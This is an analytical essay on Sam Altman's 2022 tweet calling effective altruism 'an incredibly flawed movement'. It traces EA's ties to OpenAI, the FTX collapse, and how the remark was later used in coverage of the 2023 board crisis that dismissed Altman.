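# Sam Altman's remark that effective altruism is "an incredibly flawed movement"

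## OpenAI and effective altruism before November 2022

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement" that showed "very weird emergent behavior". He appears to have written this in a tweet in November 2022, days after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. People still quote the remark because OpenAI's board, which included two directors with ties to the movement, dismissed Altman a year later, and the press looked for a link between the movement and his dismissal.

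### What effective altruism is

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then act on their conclusions. It developed in the late 2000s, partly around people who compared charities by their results. Holden Karnofsky left a hedge fund and in 2007 started GiveWell, which looks for the charities that achieve the most per dollar. Charities that provide malaria bed nets are the classic example, because the nets cost little and save lives.

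Much of the reasoning in effective altruism uses expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. The journalist Karen Hao, a critic of the movement, describes an early example in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI* (2025). In 2013 William MacAskill, a co-founder of EA and then a doctoral student in philosophy, argued that a graduate could do more good by getting rich and donating than by working for a charity. If the rich donor can pay for two charity workers, at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, the donations do twenty times as much good as the graduate's own charity work. If half the good from that work would have happened anyway, the advantage doubles to forty times. Hao rightly calls the inputs arbitrary, but the general point holds even if they are changed considerably.

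This career plan is called "earning to give". In *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion*, McBain (2023) recounts how the philosopher MacAskill pitched it to Sam Bankman-Fried, a gifted American student who later founded FTX. MacAskill argued that a doctor in a poor country might save 500 lives a year, but a banker could pay the salaries of ten such doctors.

Part of the movement turned from malaria to AI because of the same arithmetic. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future, and with stakes that large even a small probability counts for a lot. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths, before counting future generations. By 2018, MacAskill was listing existential risks, global health and factory farming as three causes on which people in EA had converged. The probability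 is the weak point in the calculation, because researchers can compare villages with and without bed nets, but nobody has comparable evidence for the chance that AI wipes people out.

Few people worked on the risks of advanced AI at first. In August 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two of the small groups that studied them, each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

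### Altman's blog posts and the $30 million grant

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman was running the start-up investor Y Combinator and published a two-part blog post on AI. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a machine could wipe people out without hating them, by using resources they need in pursuit of some other goal. He recommended *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the best thing he had seen on the topic. He also wrote that "emergent behavior is always a challenge for intuition", meaning that abilities could appear in machines before anyone expected them, and seven years later he used the phrase "emergent behavior" about EA.

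In part two, Altman asked governments to regulate AI by monitoring what companies were building and requiring safeguards beyond a certain stage. He also asked them to pay for safety research. He thanked seven people for reading drafts, including Karnofsky, with a special mention for Dario Amodei, an AI researcher. So Altman was already talking to people in and around EA about AI risk. But neither part uses the words "effective altruism", and his argument rests on what machines might do, not on a theory of charity. A user of the forum LessWrong later reposted both parts as *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*.

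OpenAI began that same year as a nonprofit, with the mission of building safe AI and spreading its benefits widely. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), the largest funder associated with EA (now called Coefficient Giving), recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy was funded by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, whose foundation lists the grant as *OpenAI — General Support*. Each year's payment of $10 million was about ten times the 2015 budget of either institute that GiveWell had looked at.

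Open Philanthropy said openly that it wanted influence in return for its money. Karnofsky, by then its executive director, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee the safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy reasoned, roughly, that if AI that could transform the world arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks, so being involved was worth a lot. It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". But it had disagreed with them at the start about sharing AI broadly, since some breakthroughs might be safer if closely guarded, and it expected that more disagreements could arise.

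OpenAI had first asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. A commenter in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* remembered Altman's attitude as a relaxed invitation to join in, "no worries if not", rather than an attempt to sell a board seat to close a deal. One forum recollection deserves only modest weight, but it fits Open Philanthropy's own account.

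The people involved were also unusually close. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. (Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and, as Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) has it, came back as a director in September 2026.)

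### Toner and McCauley

In February 2018, OpenAI listed four directors: Altman, Karnofsky, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI, 2018). In the same announcement, it welcomed a new donor, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gave to EA causes. A year later, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return, at most 100 times their investment for those in the first round (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit's board kept control of the company, so each board member had a say in the business, including who ran it.

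Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was on OpenAI's board by March 2019, when it had eight members. Her clearest tie to EA is her trusteeship of the charity Effective Ventures UK. She joined its board in 2021 and was about to step down in February 2024, according to the charity's notice *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*. Effective Ventures was the legal home of two of the movement's central organisations, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. McCauley had already been a director of OpenAI for about two years when she became a trustee.

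Helen Toner's tie to effective altruism was through work. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment on 8 September 2021, when she was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and mentioned her earlier job at Open Philanthropy, where she had advised on AI strategy. Altman said OpenAI was "delighted to add her leadership to our board". Toner is often said to have inherited Karnofsky's seat. The blog Astral Codex Ten says this in a passage that Scene Wiki's *Tasha McCauley* reproduces, though the blog's author admits not knowing how McCauley got her seat. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a seat reserved for Open Philanthropy.

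*Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, offers a crude measure of such ties from late 2023. Toner's name had come up 87 times on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and McCauley's 24 times. The name of Adam D'Angelo, another director whom journalists had grouped with them, had not come up at all. Before Altman's dismissal, OpenAI had said that none of its directors were effective altruists. Obsolete rejects that claim for Toner and McCauley, and given their records it is hard to defend unless "effective altruist" covers only people who call themselves that.

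Altman shared EA's worry about AI, asked its largest funder for money and welcomed its people onto his board, but he doesn't call himself an effective altruist in the 2015 posts or in the welcome to Toner, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Hao describes him as one. The nearest anyone comes is "value-aligned", which Open Philanthropy applied to OpenAI's leaders as a group when explaining why it was about to give them $30 million. The lack of a declaration is limited evidence that he wasn't an effective altruist, since a press release about a new director is an odd place to declare one's moral philosophy. But his worry about AI doesn't show that he was one. Obsolete points out that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking also feared superintelligent machines, and nobody counts them as members of the movement.

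### The founding of Anthropic

Some of the people who linked OpenAI most closely to EA left around the start of 2021. Dario Amodei, vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, vice president of safety and policy, founded a rival, Anthropic, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

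Hao traces the split to a disagreement over how seriously to take the chance that AI could devastate civilisation. She writes that Dario Amodei thought Altman had been less than open about a deal with Microsoft and told people what they wanted to hear, which Amodei considered dangerous given what OpenAI was building. According to Hao, many people who feared AI came to distrust Altman after the split, while others couldn't tell which side he was on, because he had at different times seemed sympathetic both to them and to those who wanted to go faster. The quarrel came nearly two years before FTX's collapse, so the November 2022 tweet may not have been purely a reaction to a crypto fraud, although Hao's chapter doesn't show that Altman blamed EA for the departures.

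Anthropic's first investors came largely from the same community. Tallinn led a $124 million round, which Anthropic (2021) announced in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. On 29 April 2022 Anthropic announced its next round, of $580 million, led by Bankman-Fried.

### Bankman-Fried and the collapse of FTX

By then Bankman-Fried was the most prominent example of earning to give. He had taken MacAskill's advice, made a fortune in crypto through FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, and pledged to give it away. Roose (2023), in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, called him "the most famous E.A. of all". At the start of 2022 he announced the FTX Future Fund, a charity that planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Hao cites estimates that funding for EA-backed work on AI safety passed $100 million in both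 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that a year over the previous seven years, and credits much of the increase to the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy.

About $500 million of FTX's money went into Anthropic, for a stake of roughly 8 percent. The crypto news site Unchained dates the purchase to 2021, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's announcement of the round in April 2022. In the autumn of 2022, the most prominent donor in EA was also the largest investor in the latest round of Anthropic, which Altman's former colleagues had founded to compete with OpenAI. In 2024 FTX's bankruptcy estate agreed to sell two-thirds of the stake for $884 million.

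FTX collapsed within days in November 2022. The trade outlet CoinDesk published a balance sheet that, according to Fortune (2024), seemed to show Alameda relying far too heavily on FTT, a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX couldn't pay, and it filed for bankruptcy. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*), Bankman-Fried had his staff alter FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited amounts. He stole over $8 billion from customers and spent it on investments, political donations and property, among other things.

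The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November. In their open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and other colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded their grants, and that they would probably be unable to keep many promises to grantees.

People in EA immediately began to ask who had known what. According to Obsolete, early staff at Alameda tried to force Bankman-Fried out in April 2018 over dishonesty and reckless risks, and when that failed they resigned together and warned the Centre for Effective Altruism. He stayed on the board of its US branch until 2019. In the comments under the resignation letter, one former Alameda employee remembered telling a handful of people at the time that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell. Another commenter had heard from almost everyone he asked that Bankman-Fried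 lied far more than most people, though none of them expected large-scale fraud. Others doubted that the movement's leaders had known so much. The commenters were writing from memory during a scandal, some under pseudonyms. Even on a cautious reading, warnings about this prominent donor had circulated privately while other people in EA kept promoting him.

When Altman wrote his tweet, Bankman-Fried's company had filed for bankruptcy, there were reports of missing customer money, and the whole team of the company's charitable fund had just quit. Bankman-Fried had not yet been charged. Police in the Bahamas arrested him in December 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

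## What Altman wrote in November 2022

### The wording

People quote two phrases from Altman's remark, "incredibly flawed movement" and "very weird emergent behavior". *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023) brought the remark to a wide readership a year after he made it.

The rest of the wording is uncertain. A tweet could hold 280 characters in 2022, and the two phrases take up 54, so as much as four-fifths of the message could be missing. The missing text matters most for judging what Altman thought of the individual people in EA, because the two phrases are consistent with him praising them, mocking them or not mentioning them at all. The word that joins the phrases also comes from whoever is quoting, so it is unclear whether Altman wrote that EA "shows" weird behaviour, which would describe a lasting trait, or "showed" it, in which case he may only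 have been thinking of the previous fortnight.

It's also unclear whether Altman was replying to someone. If someone had just asked him whether EA was to blame for Bankman-Fried, "flawed movement" would be a narrower verdict than if he had raised the subject himself. No other tweet by Altman about EA from 2022 or 2023 has turned up to compare it with.

### The date

The source appears to be tweet 1593046526284410880. A commenter discussing EA's press coverage after the board crisis linked to it as the Altman tweet quoted in an online encyclopedia's article on EA. That article quotes the same two phrases from Altman, so this is very probably the right tweet. But the encyclopedia's editors now cite the newspaper article, so the match depends on one commenter's link.

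The number is useful because it contains the time of posting. Twitter builds each tweet's number from three parts. The first is the time in milliseconds since a starting point in November 2010, the second identifies the machine that issued the number, and the third is a counter, in case one machine issues several numbers in the same millisecond. The machine and the counter take up the last 22 binary digits, so dividing by 2^22 (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder leaves only the time:

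1593046526284410880 ÷ 4,194,304 = 379,811,889,239, remainder 1,716,224

Computers usually count time from the start of 1970, and Twitter's starting point came 1,288,834,974,657 milliseconds after that. Adding the two gives:

379,811,889,239 + 1,288,834,974,657 = 1,668,646,863,896

Counting that many milliseconds from the start of 1970 gives 01:01 UTC on 17 November 2022, which was 5:01 pm on Wednesday 16 November in California.

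The remainder is a small check on whether the commenter copied the number correctly. It is exactly 419 times 4,096, which means machine 419 issued the number with its counter at zero. Zero is common because a machine seldom issues two numbers in the same millisecond, but a random string of digits would produce it only once in 4,096 tries. So the number almost certainly belongs to a real tweet, though the arithmetic can't show what Altman wrote in it.

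If this date is right, Altman wrote the remark five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy and two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That was a year and a day before the board dismissed him, while Toner and McCauley were board members. Readers who first see the remark in an account of the board crisis could easily mistake it for his judgment of the people who dismissed him.

### A judgement on a movement

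Altman called effective altruism flawed as a movement. EA is also an idea about how to give, and a person can accept that idea while thinking badly of the movement. His criticism doesn't address whether malaria nets are a good buy or whether advanced AI could kill everyone. Altman had publicly shared that fear about AI since 2015.

He also didn't name a flaw, at least in the words people quote. "Incredibly" conveys how strongly he felt but not why. "Weird" is vaguer still, since weird behaviour may be harmful, harmless or even admirable, like giving a kidney to a stranger. The only term with much content is "emergent behavior".

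Emergent behaviour is what a group does because of how its members affect one another, without any of them having to intend it. In a traffic jam, for example, every driver wants to go forward, but each brakes a little because the car in front has braked, and the jam moves backward along the road. Nobody could find the jam by inspecting a single car. When Altman used the term about machines in 2015, he emphasized surprise.

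If Altman used "emergent" carefully, his remark is less harsh on EA's members than an accusation of bad faith would be, because decent people can produce bad behaviour as a group. But one word in a tweet is weak evidence for that reading. People in technology use "emergent" loosely, and he may only have meant that EA had turned out strange.

### What the weird behaviour might have been

Hao's chapter *Gods and Demons* gives several examples that fit the term, though she doesn't connect them with the tweet. One is how people in EA choose what to work on. The movement's founders told them to look for problems that are big in scale, fixable with relatively little time or money, and unfairly neglected. If everyone applied this test alone, they should spread out, because each newcomer to a problem makes it less neglected. But EA's leaders also recommended particular problems, and donors funded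 work on them, which created jobs. Hao describes funding for AI safety and belief in AI risk reinforcing each other in 2021 and 2022, and concludes that a movement that professed independent thinking was moving quickly in the opposite direction.

She writes that newcomers were "indoctrinated", which suggests that somebody indoctrinated them, but her own evidence can be explained without that. A student who reads that AI is the most important problem, sees that grants are available for work on it, and makes friends at the conferences can end up agreeing with everybody else without being pushed. People may also have agreed because they had looked at the same evidence. Language models had improved a great deal between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and a pandemic had just vindicated EA's earlier warnings, so agreement alone doesn't show that people had stopped thinking for themselves.

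Hao also gives the movement's social life as an example. She writes that people in EA in Silicon Valley mostly worked, lived and slept with other people in EA, and that this closeness, combined with the tech industry's sexism, led to growing allegations of sexual harassment and abuse. Altman lived in San Francisco and could have heard such stories, but the best-known magazine articles about them came out in 2023, so they are a less likely subject for his November 2022 tweet.

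EA's effect on his own company is a better candidate. According to Hao, people on EA and AI safety forums encouraged one another to take jobs at the major AI labs, especially those they thought needed watching, including OpenAI. This was sensible for the people taking the jobs, since insiders can have more influence than outsiders. It also meant that Altman had some applicants who wanted to work at OpenAI partly because they were worried about what it might do.

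Hao lists techniques that began as AI safety projects and went on to make OpenAI a commercial success. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. A community that wanted AI developed slowly and carefully had therefore helped to make it sell, and many of the people who feared AI came to feel that Altman had co-opted their work.

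In the case of FTX, the early warnings about Bankman-Fried could have had no effect even if nobody planned a cover-up. Someone who hears a rumour may assume that the leaders already know. A leader may assume that professional investors have checked the company's books, and a charity with staff to pay has little reason to investigate its donor's past. Each of them behaves fairly ordinarily, but together they give a dishonest man a reputation for exceptional goodness. This is a guess at how it could have worked, and some individuals may deserve more blame than it suggests.

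The date suggests that Altman was writing about FTX, which was the main reason people were discussing EA that week. Hao writes that EA fell out of fashion in the tech industry as quickly as it had caught on, and that many people dropped the label. Altman was therefore criticising EA when many others were also turning away from it. It would have taken much more nerve to write the same words in the spring of 2022, when Bankman-Fried was rich and admired.

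### Moskovitz and MacAskill

When Altman wrote, people inside EA had already been arguing publicly for several days about its share of the blame. Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt*, published on 14 November 2022, included reactions from Dustin Moskovitz and William MacAskill.

Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants, tweeted that EA had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or given him "a convenient rationalization" for it. "Either is bad," he added. Both men had signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of one's wealth, Bankman-Fried only that June. With FTX bankrupt, Moskovitz was again by far the most important donor to the movement he was criticising.

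The first of the two possibilities in his tweet is that EA's ideas helped to cause the fraud. It's easy to see how they might have. Suppose a trader cares only about expected value and can repeatedly stake everything on a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the money and a 49 percent chance of losing it all. Each bet raises the expected amount by 2 percent, so by that standard the trader should keep betting. After ten rounds the expected amount is up by about 22 percent, but the chance of having any money left is about 1 in 840. Someone who reasons this way, and who thinks the winnings will save lives, could talk himself into terrible risks.

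The second possibility is that Bankman-Fried would have behaved the same way without EA, and that the talk of saving lives made his behavior easier to excuse. Moskovitz didn't choose between the two, and in mid-November 2022 he could hardly have known which was true.

Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, rejected the idea that EA's ethics could justify what had happened. Blockworks' *Ineffective Altruist* quotes his tweet that "no plausible ethics" lets a person lose money trading and then gamble with other people's money to win it back. He is right about the ethics, because even someone who only counts consequences has to count the harm to the ruined customers and to every charity that took the money. But Moskovitz had raised a question about psychology. People can misuse a theory to justify what it would forbid if properly applied, and a theory that involves weighing enormous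 benefits against ordinary rules may be easier to misuse than most.

MacAskill had recruited Bankman-Fried to earning to give, so he had more to explain than anyone except Bankman-Fried himself. According to Blockworks, MacAskill resigned as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund and wrote that he had put his trust in Bankman-Fried. He also wrote that if those involved had deceived people and committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". Making the criticism conditional was fair at that stage. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Statement on recent events* (2022), posted on 12 November, made the same conditional criticism. The Centre's staff called integrity a requirement of EA and added that "effective altruism is not about a single individual".

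MacAskill and the Centre were defending EA's principles. That answers people who thought EA approved of fraud, but it does little to answer the charge Altman made four days after the Centre's statement. A movement also includes its donors, its habits and its ways of deciding whom to trust, and all of these can go wrong even when its written principles are sound. So MacAskill could be right that Bankman-Fried had betrayed EA's principles, and Altman could still be right about the movement. If anything, better principles would make it harder to explain how a movement that held them had made Bankman-Fried its most famous member.

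Moskovitz came closer to Altman's view, since he too thought something was wrong with EA itself. But he was more specific than Altman, whose two phrases give a reader much less to check. Moskovitz named the man and the conduct, and he described two ways EA might have contributed, so a reader could look for evidence of either.

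## How the remark was used in the 2023 board crisis

### The dismissal and Altman's return

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. The four were Toner, McCauley, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. They also removed the remaining director, Greg Brockman, as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours.

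OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors dismiss Altman without warning anyone or holding a formal meeting. Three members, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, had resigned from the board before the dismissal. By then, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the board had arguably tilted away from corporate interests.

The only reason the directors gave for firing Altman was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which they said made it harder for them to do their job. The forum post *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* reproduces the announcement. The directors gave no example of anything he had concealed, so people had to guess what had led to the firing. Effective altruism was an obvious guess, since a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried only two weeks earlier.

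Altman was out for five days. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) recounts that Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into OpenAI, openly backed him. Microsoft also offered him and his colleagues jobs. The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and then Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. On the Monday after his dismissal, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal had derailed a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

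Altman returned on 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo kept his, and the economist Lawrence Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined him on the new board.

### The undated quotation

McMillan and Seetharaman published their article in The Wall Street Journal on the day Altman returned, under a headline that ended "and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI". They described the turmoil as another blow to effective altruism after Bankman-Fried's conviction, and they quoted Altman's two phrases about the movement. Altman had probably written the remark about half a year before a tour he made in the spring of 2023. But the article gave no date for the phrases and quoted them right after a sentence about the tour, so a reader would naturally place the remark in 2023, perhaps on the tour itself.

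The two reporters also left out that the remark was a tweet, written just after FTX went bankrupt. Without that background, Altman seems to be in open conflict with the people about to dismiss him. The quotation may still be accurate. Reporters covering a five-day crisis have to leave things out, and these two need not have meant to mislead anyone.

OpenAI told the same reporters that effective altruism was not one of its values. It had also been distancing itself from the movement before the crisis. In the week of the dismissal, a spokesman told the news site VentureBeat that none of OpenAI's directors were effective altruists, according to The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023). When an undated, year-old tweet appears beside a new statement like the one in the Journal, the tweet reads as current company policy.

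The remark then spread to the online encyclopedia's entry on effective altruism, to which editors added much criticism during the crisis or soon after. The entry still doesn't say when Altman used the two phrases, and neither does the Journal article it cites. The next sentence covers the concerns about AI risk among the directors who dismissed him, with nothing to show that a year separates the two subjects. At least one editor seems to have found the passage inadequate, because the quotation is tagged as needing further explanation.

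### The case that effective altruism drove the dismissal

Vinod Khosla, who describes himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote in an opinion piece for The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism and its misapplication could have set back the benefits of AI, such as free doctors for everyone. He also thinks that companies generally do best under their founders, and that the benefits founders bring far outweigh the risk of bad ones. An investor with that view would probably have objected to Altman's dismissal whatever the directors' philosophy.

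Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, wrote that "if this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had just "torched $80B of value". "Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow AI down. The term comes from effective accelerationism, which, as Hao explains in *Gods and Demons*, began largely as a joke at EA's expense and became a sincere belief that technology should advance as fast as possible. People tend to overlook the "if" in Armstrong's accusation. Roberts (2023) quoted him in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, but conceded that nobody could be sure how much EA had contributed to the crisis.

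The Daily Beast argued outright that the dismissal was about ideology and not misconduct. It cited an OpenAI executive's statement that the board had not acted in response to "malfeasance", and concluded that the complaint about candour must have been a pretext. It also pointed to the directors' connections. Toner and McCauley both sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Toner's employer at Georgetown had started with nearly $100 million from Open Philanthropy. The article added that Sutskever had commissioned a wooden effigy of a dangerous AI and set it on fire, and that Shear had said he would cut the pace of AI development from ten to two.

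The connections are mostly real, but the argument is poor. Malfeasance usually means serious wrongdoing, such as financial crime, and a chief executive can mislead a board for years without committing any. Shear had no vote on the firing, since the board hired him two days after it. Fear of AI doesn't distinguish Altman from the people who dismissed him, since he had signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI in May 2023, as had D'Angelo, Sutskever and Murati. A belief both sides held can't explain much about why they fell out, though they could still have disagreed about how fast to develop AI.

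Reporters at the news site Semafor blamed EA's inexperience and insularity for the way the board bungled the dismissal, and called EA's followers "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". This criticism could be true even if the directors had excellent reasons to act. By Semafor's count, three of the six directors (Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo) had "deep ties" to the movement, and Sutskever's views were sympathetic to it. Tallinn, who had donated to both EA causes and OpenAI, told Semafor that the crisis showed the "fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes".

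Garrison Lovely replied the next day in Obsolete, and much of his reply concerns D'Angelo. Semafor had tied D'Angelo to EA because he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company Asana, and repeated some of EA's worries about AI. Semafor gave no links to examples of those worries. None of the long-time members of the movement Lovely asked considered D'Angelo one of them. Lovely also pointed out that D'Angelo and Sutskever had each co-founded a company worth billions, so half of the people who voted against Altman were not recluses. He asked whether the other two were supposed to have made them incompetent.

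Lovely also pointed out that Bankman-Fried had put $10 million into Semafor before its launch, out of $25 million raised, and that Semafor had discussed him in the article without disclosing this. The omission is embarrassing for Semafor but has no bearing on D'Angelo.

Lovely has the stronger argument about D'Angelo. Sharing a boardroom with Moskovitz is a business tie, and Altman came back to a board that still included D'Angelo, which would be odd if D'Angelo had just led a coup for a movement Altman despised. Lovely doesn't really try to defend the board's competence. He agrees that the directors botched the job and thinks EA would benefit from more respect for experience.

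Dismissing Altman took four votes, and Toner and McCauley had only two. Anyone who blames EA for the dismissal therefore also has to explain why D'Angelo and Sutskever went along.

### Later evidence about the board's reasons

Effective altruism played a part in the weeks before the dismissal, though not in the way Khosla and Armstrong supposed. In October 2023 Toner and colleagues published an academic paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety and seemed to criticise OpenAI for stoking hype. Altman told her that she had harmed the company, then approached other directors individually about replacing her. According to The New Yorker, when some of them compared notes, they felt that he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. A person familiar with Altman's side conceded that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied that he had tried to manipulate the board.

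The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders worried the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists". Two days before Altman's dismissal, they discussed this in an online chat that included Sutskever, and one senior executive wrote that the company needed more independence, meaning distance from EA. At most, the chat hastened Sutskever's move against Altman, because talk of dismissing Altman went back to October, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup*. In this episode, the people with strong feelings about EA were the executives who wanted to end the company's association with it.

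The new board promised a review, which Taylor and Summers oversaw. They picked two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, went through more than 30,000 documents and found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes Taylor telling reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust". He also said that the old board had acted in good faith and that its concerns had not been about product safety, security or the company's finances.

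If Taylor is right, the case against EA is much weaker, because a board acting on fear of AI would surely have been worried about safety. But the new board had an interest in making Taylor's claim, since it was about to give Altman his seat back and no company wants to hear that its directors thought its products were dangerous. The lawyers also found that the old board had acted within its discretion and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. That wording leaves open the possibility that his conduct gave the board good reason to remove him.

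OpenAI never published a report on the review. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz revisited it in an investigation for The New Yorker, which Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #16* quotes at length. Many current and former employees told them that they were shocked by how little OpenAI had disclosed. Altman said he believed that the directors who joined after his return had all received oral briefings on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". The review is therefore decent evidence that trust broke down, which nobody disputes, but weaker evidence of why.

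Toner's explanation grew more specific with time. When she left the board, she said the decision to fire Altman had been about the board's "ability to effectively supervise the company" (Gizmodo, *The Old OpenAI Board*). On a podcast in May 2024, she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, as Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Two executives had brought evidence to the board and, according to ITPro, used the phrase "psychological abuse".

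Toner had been widely blamed for a fiasco and had strong reason to present her decision well. Still, most of her examples would trouble a director of any company, even one who had never thought about human extinction. One example was that the board learned about the company's biggest product from social media.

Sutskever's evidence is useful because he wrote it down before anyone had to defend the dismissal. He assembled about seventy pages of internal messages and other material, and sent them to fellow directors as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. Farrow and Marantz found no single damning item in the material. According to Mowshowitz's excerpts, it collected smaller alleged deceptions, such as offering the same job to two people, telling contradictory stories about who would appear on a live stream, and misleading people about safety requirements.

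Journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 book about OpenAI gives a similar account, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt, describes as one of conflicts, accusations and shifting alliances. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), which appears to draw on the same reporting, reports that Sutskever told Toner he had lost trust in Altman partly because Altman set senior employees against each other. It also reports that when Murati raised complaints with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until she made clear that she didn't plan to share her feedback with the board. The extent of Murati's role in the dismissal is disputed. The New York Times named her and Sutskever as major sources for the board, but she strongly denied it, as Mowshowitz noted at the time in *OpenAI: The Board Expands*.

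None of these people names effective altruism as the reason, but the directors' views on AI still seem to have played a part. Sutskever's complaint, in the passages that Mowshowitz reproduces, was that Altman's behaviour was wrong for a place trying to build safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can). As McCauley left a briefing by Altman that had lasted hours, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman hadn't mentioned it, so the incident involved both a safety problem and a failure of candour.

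Hao gives ideology the largest role. In *Gods and Demons* she presents the crisis as a clash between "Doomers", who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and "Boomers", who want to build it as fast as possible. But ideology and distrust can go together, because a director who thinks the fate of humanity depends on OpenAI will tolerate less deception than one who thinks it is a software business. They went together in her account of Dario Amodei's departure.

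A modest version of the case is still plausible, in which Altman's conduct was the reason for the dismissal and fear of AI made Toner, McCauley and Sutskever take that conduct more seriously. Writing about the crisis in The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley described the departure of senior safety staff as a bad sign for OpenAI's self-governance (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). They plainly cared about safety, but they had also kept Altman in his job through the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to slow him down.

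### What a year-old tweet can add

The tweet is evidence of Altman's opinion of effective altruism, but the dispute is over the motives of four other people. It is weak evidence that EA drove the dismissal, since a long feud between Altman and his EA-linked directors might have led to both the tweet and the dismissal. But FTX had just collapsed when Altman wrote it, and he could easily have written the same words without a feud.

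The tweet is weak evidence that EA drove the dismissal, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a reader starts out at 50 percent on that claim, and that Altman had a 30 percent chance of writing such a tweet if a feud was under way and a 25 percent chance if it wasn't. The tweet then raises the odds from 1:1 to 1.2:1, or about 55 percent. Any one of the later accounts should move a reader further than that.

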